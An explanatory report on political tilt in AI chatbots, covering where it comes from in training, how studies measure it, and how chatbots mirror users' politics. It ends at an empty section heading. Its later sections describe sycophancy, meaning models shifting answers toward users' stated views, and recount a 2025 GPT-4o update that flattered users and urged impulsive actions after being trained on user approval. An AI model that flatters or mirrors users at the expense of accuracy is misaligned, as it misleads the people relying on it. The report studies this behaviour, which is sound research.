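# Political tilt and persuasion in AI chatbots, and what they could do to collective decisions

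## How chatbots come to express political views, and what collective decisions need

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users in the United States, and its rivals include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. People use chatbots to look things up, get work done and ask for advice, and some of what they ask is political. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots and about a quarter use one every day.

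A chatbot's political answers come from several stages of training, and from instructions and information the program receives after training. A political leaning can enter at any of these points, even though nobody writes out the answers in advance. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a question that divides many countries, can serve as an example.

### Learning from text

A chatbot is built on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. At each step, the computer compares the model's prediction with the word that really came next and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more probable. After a great many repetitions, the result is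 a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet an assistant. Given the minimum wage question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

When a base model does answer, it follows patterns in its training documents. If more of them say that a higher minimum wage lifts families out of poverty than say that it puts young workers out of work, the model will give the first claim a higher probability. The surrounding words also matter, since a paragraph in the style of a union newsletter is likely to end differently from one in the style of a chamber of commerce. A base model can therefore express a range of views, and how likely each is depends on who writes online and which pages the developers kept.

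Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tried to measure those weights in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training data of three openly published models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the documents used to train the base models leaned left or right. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, and the true ratio may be higher because the sorting missed left-leaning documents more often. The researchers then compared the positions in the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state, and found an average correlation of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. The correlation is strong, but it covers few issues and doesn't prove that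 changing the documents would change the answers.

### Raters and written guidelines

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins by training the model to imitate sample conversations, which teach it what an answer looks like. An answer to a question about the minimum wage might be a summary of the arguments on each side, a recommendation or a polite refusal. Politics is a small part of this material, but Ceron and colleagues found that the political content was more lopsided than in the web text, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by more than six to one in OLMo 3's sample conversations.

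Next, human raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Suppose 55 raters in 100 prefer the answer that is slightly more favorable to a wage rise. Training pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores higher rather than toward a 55–45 split, so a narrow majority among raters can become a consistent lean in the chatbot's answers.

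A chatbot may lean politically even if its raters have no political purpose and are told to reward only the truth. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment on reward models trained on true and false statements, after the researchers had removed the openly political items they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher than matching right-leaning ones. The true statements in the training data may share subjects or wording with left-leaning ones, or the left-leaning half of the test pairs may have contained fewer errors. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

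Written guidelines are a more deliberate influence. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith ask for balanced information on political questions and, by default, no unsolicited political opinions. They also ask for several perspectives wherever "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Somebody therefore has to decide, for example, whether the research on job losses from the minimum wage amounts to a consensus that the chatbot should report as a finding, or whether it should describe a dispute. Either choice is likely to please one side more. Developers can train chatbots directly toward such guidelines. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching a list of traits, one of which is that nobody could identify the speaker as conservative or liberal.

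Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters most, and the answer seems to depend on the subject. On left–right issues, the direction of the tilt appears early. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 took the same sides before and after post-training, though it was the only model they could follow through every stage. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The base models already favoured Biden, and post-training widened the gap by nearly half on neutral questions.

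In disputes between countries, a developer's choices can evidently create a preference that was not visible after training on raw text alone. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and finished models short accounts of incidents such as a border skirmish or a downed aircraft, and made them choose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families had moved in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region. The largest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All of these models were small, most of the other shifts were much milder, and a forced choice may fail to bring out a leaning that a base model does have. On the minimum wage, a domestic left–right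 issue, post-training more probably strengthens an existing leaning than creates one.

### What changes an answer after training

The operator, the company that offers a chatbot to the public, normally gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not usually see. Anthropic puts its rules on political balance there as well as in training, and reports that they can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. Other companies that build products on the same model can write different instructions. For example, a restaurant owners' association and a trade union could use the same model to offer wage advisers that argue opposite sides.

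In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes a ranking of instructions in which certain safety rules always hold. Objectivity is a default that outside developers and users can explicitly override. The company also commits to never using system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

When a chatbot searches the web, it sends a query to a search engine, copies text from some of the results into the conversation and writes its answer from that text. This can correct figures that have gone out of date since training, but an answer about wages may also rely on whichever think tank, newspaper or campaign group ranked highest that day.

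Many chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations or let people save facts about themselves, and this information can affect later answers. Someone who once mentioned running a café might get an answer that opens with payroll costs, while a care worker might get one that opens with rent. Mirroring occurs when the substance of an answer moves toward views the user has stated or seems to hold. It is a form of sycophancy, the broader tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Political tilt, by contrast, is a tendency to favour one side's positions or arguments when the user has given no political cue.

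The political views a chatbot expresses can even depend on the language of the question. Bladon and Bent found that the French model Mistral disfavoured France when they asked in English and mildly favoured it when they asked in French. The size of the change is uncertain because Mistral often gave neither of the permitted answers.

### What a group needs in order to decide well

In collective decision-making, many people form judgements, argue with one another and settle a matter by vote or compromise. The result, such as a country's minimum wage, applies to everyone, including those who opposed it.

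To decide well on a proposed minimum wage, people need information they can use, such as how many workers earn less than that and what happened in places that tried it. Chatbots could help with that. In Pew's survey, 58% of chatbot users said the tools help them be informed and 10% said the tools hurt, although people are not always good judges of how informed they are.

Voters will get some of the facts wrong, but this does limited damage as long as they are wrong in different ways. If some people overestimate the job losses and others underestimate them, much of the error cancels out in a large vote. But when everybody takes the same wrong number from the same source, the error doesn't cancel out, no matter how many people vote.

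Argument also requires some shared facts, or people are in effect debating different bills. People also need to hear opposing reasons. A supporter of the rise who has never heard a small employer's case can't answer it, and is unlikely to think of a compromise, such as a slower phase-in or a lower rate for small firms, that would win the employer over.

These needs conflict. When everyone relies on a single source of information, they have plenty of facts in common but repeat all of that source's mistakes. Spreading people across thousands of unconnected sources makes their mistakes more varied but leaves them fewer shared facts to argue from.

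### What "biased" can mean

How many jobs a wage rise would eliminate is a question of fact, even if the evidence is hard to interpret. Two people who agree on every number can still vote differently, because they may have different values about whether better pay for many workers justifies lost jobs for a few. Most divisive topics involve both facts and values, so people who call a chatbot biased may be making quite different complaints.

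People who call a chatbot politically biased may mean that it is inaccurate, for example because it says that a wage rise never leads to job losses, or always does. They may instead mean that it is unrepresentative. If the public splits 60–40 on the rise and a chatbot backs it 99 times in 100, its answers do not reflect public opinion, whether or not the position is sound. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this second sense when it compared the spread of language models' answers to 1,498 Pew poll questions with that of the American public's answers.

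People who call a chatbot biased may also mean that its answers are one-sided. A chatbot can write three careful paragraphs for a proposal and a few bullet points against it without a single false sentence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* measures this kind of asymmetric coverage, along with the model's expression of personal opinions.

Fixing one of these faults can cause another. If most people believe something false about the minimum wage, a chatbot that represents their views faithfully will misinform them. A chatbot that gives equal space to a well-supported claim and a baseless one is balanced but misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Ceron and colleagues prefer the term "stances" because many people take "bias" to mean a fault that needs correcting. "Political tilt" likewise describes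 which side a chatbot favours, without implying that the side is right or wrong.

### Fragmentation and convergence

People worry that chatbots could harm public decisions in two opposite ways. One is fragmentation, in which groups come to hold separate pictures of the facts and lose common ground for argument. The other is convergence, in which people's views move toward one common source, whether that source is right or wrong. For a chatbot's political leaning to lead to either outcome, several other things would also have to be true.

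| Step | Fragmentation | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | People with different politics get different answers, through mirroring or because they choose partisan chatbots, built or instructed to favour one side | People get much the same answer whoever they are, and competing chatbots lean the same way |
| Reach | Enough people in opposing groups ask about politics | Enough of the public as a whole asks about politics |
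| Influence | Beliefs about the facts move apart | Beliefs or values move toward the chatbots' position |
| Duration | The gap outlasts the conversation | The shift outlasts the conversation |
| Other influences | News, family and colleagues do not draw the groups back together | Rival sources do not draw people away from the common position |

Santurkar and colleagues raised the first worry in 2023, warning that steering a model toward the opinions of one demographic group could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. There is also some reason to worry about convergence, because many people use the same chatbot. Pew found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, against 24% for Gemini, the next most popular. Switching brands may also bring less variety than it seems to. Ceron and colleagues examined collections of web text from separate projects and found very similar positions on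 the eight policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. Askell and Carlsmith write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and they name "a homogenization of views" as a result to avoid.

Convergence improves the debate when a chatbot corrects a common mistake about what a wage bill contains. The danger is greater when the chatbot is wrong and few people have an independent way to notice, or when the disagreement is about values, which accurate information can't settle.

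Strong mirroring would increase fragmentation and weaken convergence, at least on the same point, but both could still occur in one debate. Café owners and care workers might all get the same estimate of job losses, right or wrong, but opposite accounts of whether the losses are worth it. Chatbots may also change little in either direction if few people ask them about politics or if the effects fade within days. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for that information in the autumn of 2026. That is a small group to produce either outcome, though politics can also come up when people ask about other things.

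## Whose opinions chatbots express by default

The claim that language models reflect the views of a narrow group owes much to Santurkar and colleagues, who compared nine models' answers with those of the American public in 2023. Their dataset, OpinionQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls on subjects including guns, abortion, privacy and automation. Thousands of people had answered each poll and given details such as their age, income, religion and politics, so the researchers could calculate how the whole public and each of 60 demographic groups had answered each question. The models, from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, are long out of date, but the method and the main findings still shape the debate.

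### Comparing a model with the public

A model that answers a poll question once gives only one choice, so the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter to get a spread of answers like a poll's. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.6 is then treated as a population in which 60% choose it.

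They also needed a measure of distance that respects the order of the options. One Pew question asks how much the ease of getting guns legally contributes to gun violence, with the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone in the public chose "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would be much closer to public opinion than one that always chose "not at all", but counting matching answers would give both a score of zero.

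The Wasserstein distance tells the two apart. It is the smallest total amount of movement that turns one spread of answers into the other, where moving everybody by one option costs 1. With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers turned the distance into a score between 0 and 1 and averaged it over all the questions:

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1))

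Suppose the public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across the four options on guns, while a model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. To turn the public's answers into the model's, 0.3 of the total has to move from the first option to the second, because the public has 0.4 in the first option and the model has 0.1. Then 0.5 has to move from the second option to the third (0.7 against 0.2 in the first two options), and 0.5 from the third to the fourth (0.9 against 0.4 in the first three). The distance is the sum of these amounts, 1.3, and the alignment is 1 − 1.3/3, or about 0.57.

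That number is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a model that expressed no opinion and divided its probability equally among the four options would score 0.83 on the same question. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared the models with groups of people. Each of the 60 groups resembled the overall public more closely than any of the models did, and most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

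### Which groups the models resembled

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, wealthy, well-educated, and either not religious or members of some of the smaller faiths. AI21's post-trained model still answered much like the base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift.

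Post-training also removed much of the disagreement found in a real population. The most recent OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%. Its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates but not the variety of opinion within either group. Its overall alignment with the public was lower than that of an older base model, though some of this gap may arise because the score rewards spread-out answers.

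Some groups fared badly with every model. They included people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models represent a group's opinions better when told to speak for that group. They used 22 groups and 500 especially contentious questions, and identified the group to the model in three ways: through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to answer like a member of the group. For each question they counted whichever version worked best, which was generous to the models. Most models moved closer to the group's opinions, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that were less well represented at first remained so.

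Researchers have reported much the same about newer models. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) sums up several later studies in which giving models descriptions and examples of a group narrowed the gaps but did not close them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that models' answers still vary less than people's, especially after post-training. It also warns that many studies that found models representative checked only a few demographic groups.

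The narrow range of answers matters more for convergence than the average position does. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked nine leading models neutrally worded questions about 107 disputed issues, some of them political. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. Every model agreed every time that AI is beneficial for society. On other issues, such as the ethics of drone warfare, the usual answer varied widely between models, so a person could still get a different view by switching.

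### What political quizzes measure

Many studies of models' politics use a quiz written for people. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic scale, from left to right, and a social scale, from libertarian to authoritarian. Language models nearly always score as both left-wing and libertarian. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a left lean in all six models tested, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on this quiz and on two sets of Pew questions. It also reports that such tests partly measure how models mirror the views of whoever they infer is asking. The lean seems fairly stable over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes quizzes of seven chatbots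 in which only Grok had changed much as politics shifted in Washington.

How far left a model scores depends on how researchers give the test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave 300 versions of it to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Most of the models scored libertarian-left on average, but their scores shifted noticeably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer format, and whether the model reasoned in writing before choosing an answer.

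The scoring also has faults. The exact formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues inferred it from the results of 372 randomly completed questionnaires. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score. One, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, affects neither. Because so few statements decide the economic score, changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves it by an average of 1.1 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

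Random answers tend to cancel out, so a score near the centre can come from a moderate model or from one whose answers barely depend on the statements' content. The test has hardly changed since 2001, and its centre is not calibrated to average opinion in any country today.

A political quiz may rank a wide selection of models fairly well and still be a poor guide to how far left any of them is. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that an audit by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found that more than 90% of the variation in quiz scores came from which model was answering, and less than 2% from the phrasing. Phrasing will account for more of the variation among similar models, which would explain why the results of Debevc and colleagues, whose eight models came from only two families, seem to contradict this finding.

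Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue against relying on a single left–right scale. In their audit, models with unpublished weights were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than openly available ones. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions, then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices and voters. Models often had moderate overall scores because strong positions offset each other. The same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one subject and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. Someone who asks about only one of those subjects will therefore get a strong position, despite the model's moderate overall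 score.

### The Washington Post test

People who ask a chatbot about politics usually want an explanation, which a quiz doesn't let it give. In June 2026 the Washington Post therefore put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 7% and gave both sides in the other 93%.

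Each model gave only 30 answers, so the gap between Claude and Grok amounts to a single answer. The instructions probably mattered more. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, in language suited to ninth graders (age 14 to 15), and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes repeating the test on two of the models while gradually removing these instructions.

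| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repetition with the Post's instructions | similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

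A 30-word answer has room for one or perhaps two arguments, so a model has to leave others out. The word "essay" may also have had an effect, since essays often argue for one side, but the differences in that part of the experiment were within the margin of error.

The last row of the table depends on a judgement about which questions are fair. One of the Post's questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Few Republicans would say yes, so arguing only against conquest is little evidence that a model sides with Democrats. The repetition kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule is sensible, but a different threshold would give a different figure. On the conquest question, Gemini was the only model in the Post's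 test to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's method counts that as balance, so a model can score highly by treating a fringe position as equal to the mainstream one.

Counting arguments can also miss a lean, because a model could present both sides every time and still always favour the left. The LessWrong essay therefore includes a stricter scoring of the answers to the fairer questions, without the added instructions. GPT-5.5 favoured the left-leaning side at least slightly in 72.6% of these answers, and Claude did so in 29.5%. Most of these preferences were mild. Only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing overall, and none of Claude's were. The scoring was done by other language models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but a language model that scored the Post's original answers agreed with the newspaper's own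 labels in 178 of 180 cases. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 usually presents both sides and often slightly favours the left, so its tilt is real but much weaker than the 80% figure suggests.

### Slant as users see it

Deciding which arguments count as left-leaning is hard, so Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall left the decision to the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans the anonymous answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

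Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. An Alibaba model's answer, which people saw as left-leaning, said that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

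The ratings measure perceptions, not accuracy, and Hall acknowledges that users may see a correct answer as slanted and a wrong one as neutral. Still, Republican suspicion of technology companies can't easily explain the result, because the parties agreed.

OpenAI's models had the strongest slant and Google's the weakest in both the user ratings and the Post's test, but the results for the other companies differed. Users rated DeepSeek's models as close to neutral on average and xAI's as the second most left-leaning. In the Post's test, DeepSeek's had the second-strongest slant and xAI's Grok was among the more balanced. The Post tested later versions with a different method, so the models or the method could explain the change. Either way, one year's ranking of companies does not reliably predict the next year's.

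### Everyday requests

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 looked at longer and more varied answers. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a project in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts before the Swedish parliamentary election. The texts covered 107 issues in Swedish politics and 77 kinds of writing task, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no party and were mostly near the middle of the Swedish spectrum. GPT was mostly neutral, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

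*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) found a tilt in which arguments chatbots choose and how they order them. On economic questions, Grok 4 opened with a left-wing argument in 52% of answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 60% and GPT-4o in 61%. On social questions, between 58% and 68% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. All eight models in the study leaned libertarian-left, whether measured by which arguments appeared, which came first or how much space each received. A user would struggle to notice a tilt of this size in any one conversation. OpenAI also describes its models as near-objective on neutral prompts in its own tests.

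These findings are compatible, because a model can write mostly neutral texts and still put a left-wing argument first more than half the time. The Swedish study also used a different political scale, which accounts for some of the disagreement between studies.

### When the scale or the task changes

Views that Americans call left-wing may be ordinary elsewhere. According to the LessWrong essay, even conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept public health care, but supporting it is a left-wing position in the United States. A company that serves the same model in the United States and Canada therefore can't place it at the political center of both countries.

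Barmettler, an independent researcher, compared models' political positions with those of the parties in Switzerland, where citizens vote directly on several national proposals a year. He first gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections. The models' answers agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But the models' average position on a map of parliament was only moderately left of the middle, which put it closest to two centre parties.

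Nine leading models then voted on 48 real referendums from 2021 to 2026, using the government's official summaries. The left-wing pattern disappeared, and the eight models that Barmettler could analyse tended to agree most with centre and centre-right parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the centre-right FDP. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote.

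Barmettler concludes that the familiar left lean may appear in answers to abstract questionnaires but not in concrete decisions. The result seriously challenges the quiz studies, but the comparison has weaknesses. The questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two, which by itself changes the agreement scores. The models' training data may also have included the results of many of these votes, which could partly explain why GPT-5.4 picked the winning side in 47 of the 48.

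Two models rejected most of the 48 proposals, and they rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Grok voted yes on 3 and Mistral on 8. A left–right scale would show both as moderates, although they mostly opposed change.

Refusals also distort the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reliably gave both sides in the Post's test, refused to vote in 98% of cases in Barmettler's main experiment, so he had to exclude it. Forced-choice tests may therefore lose the models that are most careful about taking sides. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused to give a position on gun control 83% of the time and on abortion 38% of the time, but it refused far less often when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. The older models in OpinionQA had refused only 1–2% of the time. Researchers who ignore refusals measure a model only on the questions it will answer,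 and those who count refusals as neutral answers make the model look more centrist.

Chatbots' political opinions also vary with the language they are asked in. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English, and more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. In the Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four national languages 98% of the time, compared with 50% for Mistral. Debevc and colleagues suspect that such differences are mostly noise, rather than a sign that a model reasons from a different culture in each language. Most of the evidence for a left lean comes from English, so it probably overstates the lean that users of other languages see.

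### Where the tilt comes from

Experiments have shown that training text, instructions and training for truthfulness can each shift the political views a model expresses. The evidence that human raters also do so is weaker. Researchers don't know how much each factor contributes to a commercial chatbot's tilt, partly because companies publish little about their training data or raters.

Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between the political leanings of training documents and models' answers. The documents leaned least on law and order, which was also the issue where the models had the weakest position. The correlation was not statistically significant for Pythia, one of the three model families, because many of its answers were unusable. Experiments by Feng and colleagues in 2023, as summarised by Triedman and Shmatikov, provide evidence of cause and effect, since training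 a model on politically slanted text shifted its answers.

Political quizzes are a poor test of base models, which often ignore the instructions and answer inconsistently. Inconsistent answers produce a score near the centre whatever the training text contained. This weakens some researchers' argument that the training text isn't responsible for chatbots' left lean because base models score near the centre and only post-trained models lean left. Santurkar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring the probability a model assigned to each answer, and found that OpenAI's base and post-trained models expressed opinions resembling those of different groups of people. At least in some models, post-training probably does more than strengthen tendencies the base model already has.

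Raters are a plausible explanation for that change. OpenAI's raters at the time were mostly young and had college degrees, and its models came to resemble people much like them. Almost none of the raters were 65 or over, and people of that age were among the worst represented. But the shortage of older raters can't have created that gap, because the base models were trained without raters and also represented older people badly. The shortage may have left the gap in place. A proper test of the raters' influence would train the same model twice, with ratings from two politically different groups.

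A company's decisions can clearly change the tilt. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, users saw less slant and rated the answers as better. The gap between Google's and OpenAI's models also suggests that developers have considerable control, since collections of web text tend to lean in much the same way. There is less evidence that companies intend the tilt. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention in Grok's answer on transgender rights, which gave only right-leaning arguments and matched the position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. But this is an inference from one answer. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, who wants companies to state which values they are building in. Unless they do, outsiders can't easily tell whether a tilt is intended.

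The developer's nationality seems to affect a chatbot's answers on some subjects but not others. Bladon and Bent found national preferences in chatbots' answers about international disputes, but Barmettler found that the developer's country made no detectable difference to answers on Swiss domestic policy.

Accuracy may account for part of the tilt. A chatbot that reports the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines will often sound liberal to an American. The same is true of tariffs, which most economists consider harmful, though Republicans used to oppose them too. This explanation fits the experiment in which reward models trained on true and false statements came to favour left-leaning statements. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that the effect was larger in bigger models. It also warns that users may take a model's answer about a policy's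 effect on employment, for example, as a summary of the research, even if the answer partly reflects an ideological assumption from training. Researchers can check for such assumptions by seeing whether a model's mistakes favour one side.

Accuracy can't explain a chatbot's preference on questions of value, such as the death penalty or how much to tax the rich. The LessWrong essay offers two other possible explanations. Training a chatbot to be agreeable and avoid harm might favour values that Americans associate with liberals. Training it to avoid racist language might also make it wary of ordinary conservative positions, if the two often appear together online. Both are plausible, but the essay doesn't test either.

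## How chatbots mirror the user's politics

Users often give clues to their politics when they talk to a chatbot. They may call a minimum wage bill a "job killer", mention a union meeting or name the party they vote for, and the chatbot's answers can shift toward the views that these details suggest. Two people who ask the same question may then get different answers, whatever the chatbot's default tilt.

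### From a cue to a fitted answer

Chatbots mirror a user's politics in response to cues. A cue can be a stated identity or opinion, or a choice of words, since people who ask about "illegal aliens" tend to vote differently from people who ask about "undocumented workers". Cues can also come from earlier conversations, through the chatbot's memory, or from custom instructions, where users describe themselves and the answers they want.

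The model receives these cues as text along with the question and computes its answer from all of it. It doesn't have to label the user a Republican or a Democrat. Certain jobs, phrases and opinions tend to occur together in the training documents, so a complaint about red tape raises the probability of text that suits a person who would make that complaint. Researchers use the term "inferred user" for the person implied by the conversation so far. Post-training can strengthen the effect, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them, even when those answers are no more truthful.

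Perez and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of mirroring in 2022. In their questions, a user states a position on politics, philosophy or language research and then asks the model to choose between two answers. A model that ignored the user's position would match it about half the time. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the same tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model. It matched the user's position between 72% and 80% of the time. On the questions about language research, telling the model to put accuracy before agreement cut the rate from 72% to 55%.

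Chatbots can respond differently to a user's stated opinion than to the user's political identity. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on invented news items that contained evidence for both sides. One item reported that stricter air quality rules had brought more investment in renewable energy but higher costs for factories. Some prompts also included a first-person opinion, a description of the user as one of nine political types, or both. Some models shifted their answers more in response to opinions and others in response to identities, and a model's sensitivity to one did not predict its sensitivity to the other. Including both usually shifted the answer less than the sum of their separate effects.

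When a user states a political identity, the model has to guess their beliefs from a stereotype. A conservative who supports a higher minimum wage may therefore get an answer tailored to views they don't hold. Fu and colleagues also gave some models a political persona through the system prompt. This changed the models' starting answers but had little effect on how far users could shift them. An operator that tells its chatbot to act as a centrist may therefore change its default answers, but the chatbot may still mirror users.

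A chatbot's memory can carry a user's political views into unrelated conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) presented ChatGPT with a user persona holding either typically Republican or typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then opened new chats and asked about other subjects. Answers for the Republican persona used "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more often. It was hard to predict what ChatGPT would save to memory. Repeating a statement up to ten times stored nothing, but eight messages discussing abortion produced a long summary of the user's views. The study used only one account with memory for each party, so some of the differences in wording may be due to chance.

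### When user approval became a training signal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

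OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

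OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's account does not mention politics, but the same kind of reward could plausibly produce political mirroring. If Democrats and Republicans both give a thumbs-up to answers they agree with, then giving everyone the same answer means that approval from one side offsets disapproval from the other. A model that gives users on each side answers they agree with would win approval from both, so training on approval would favour mirroring wherever the conversation contains enough cues about the user's politics.

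### Changing only who asks

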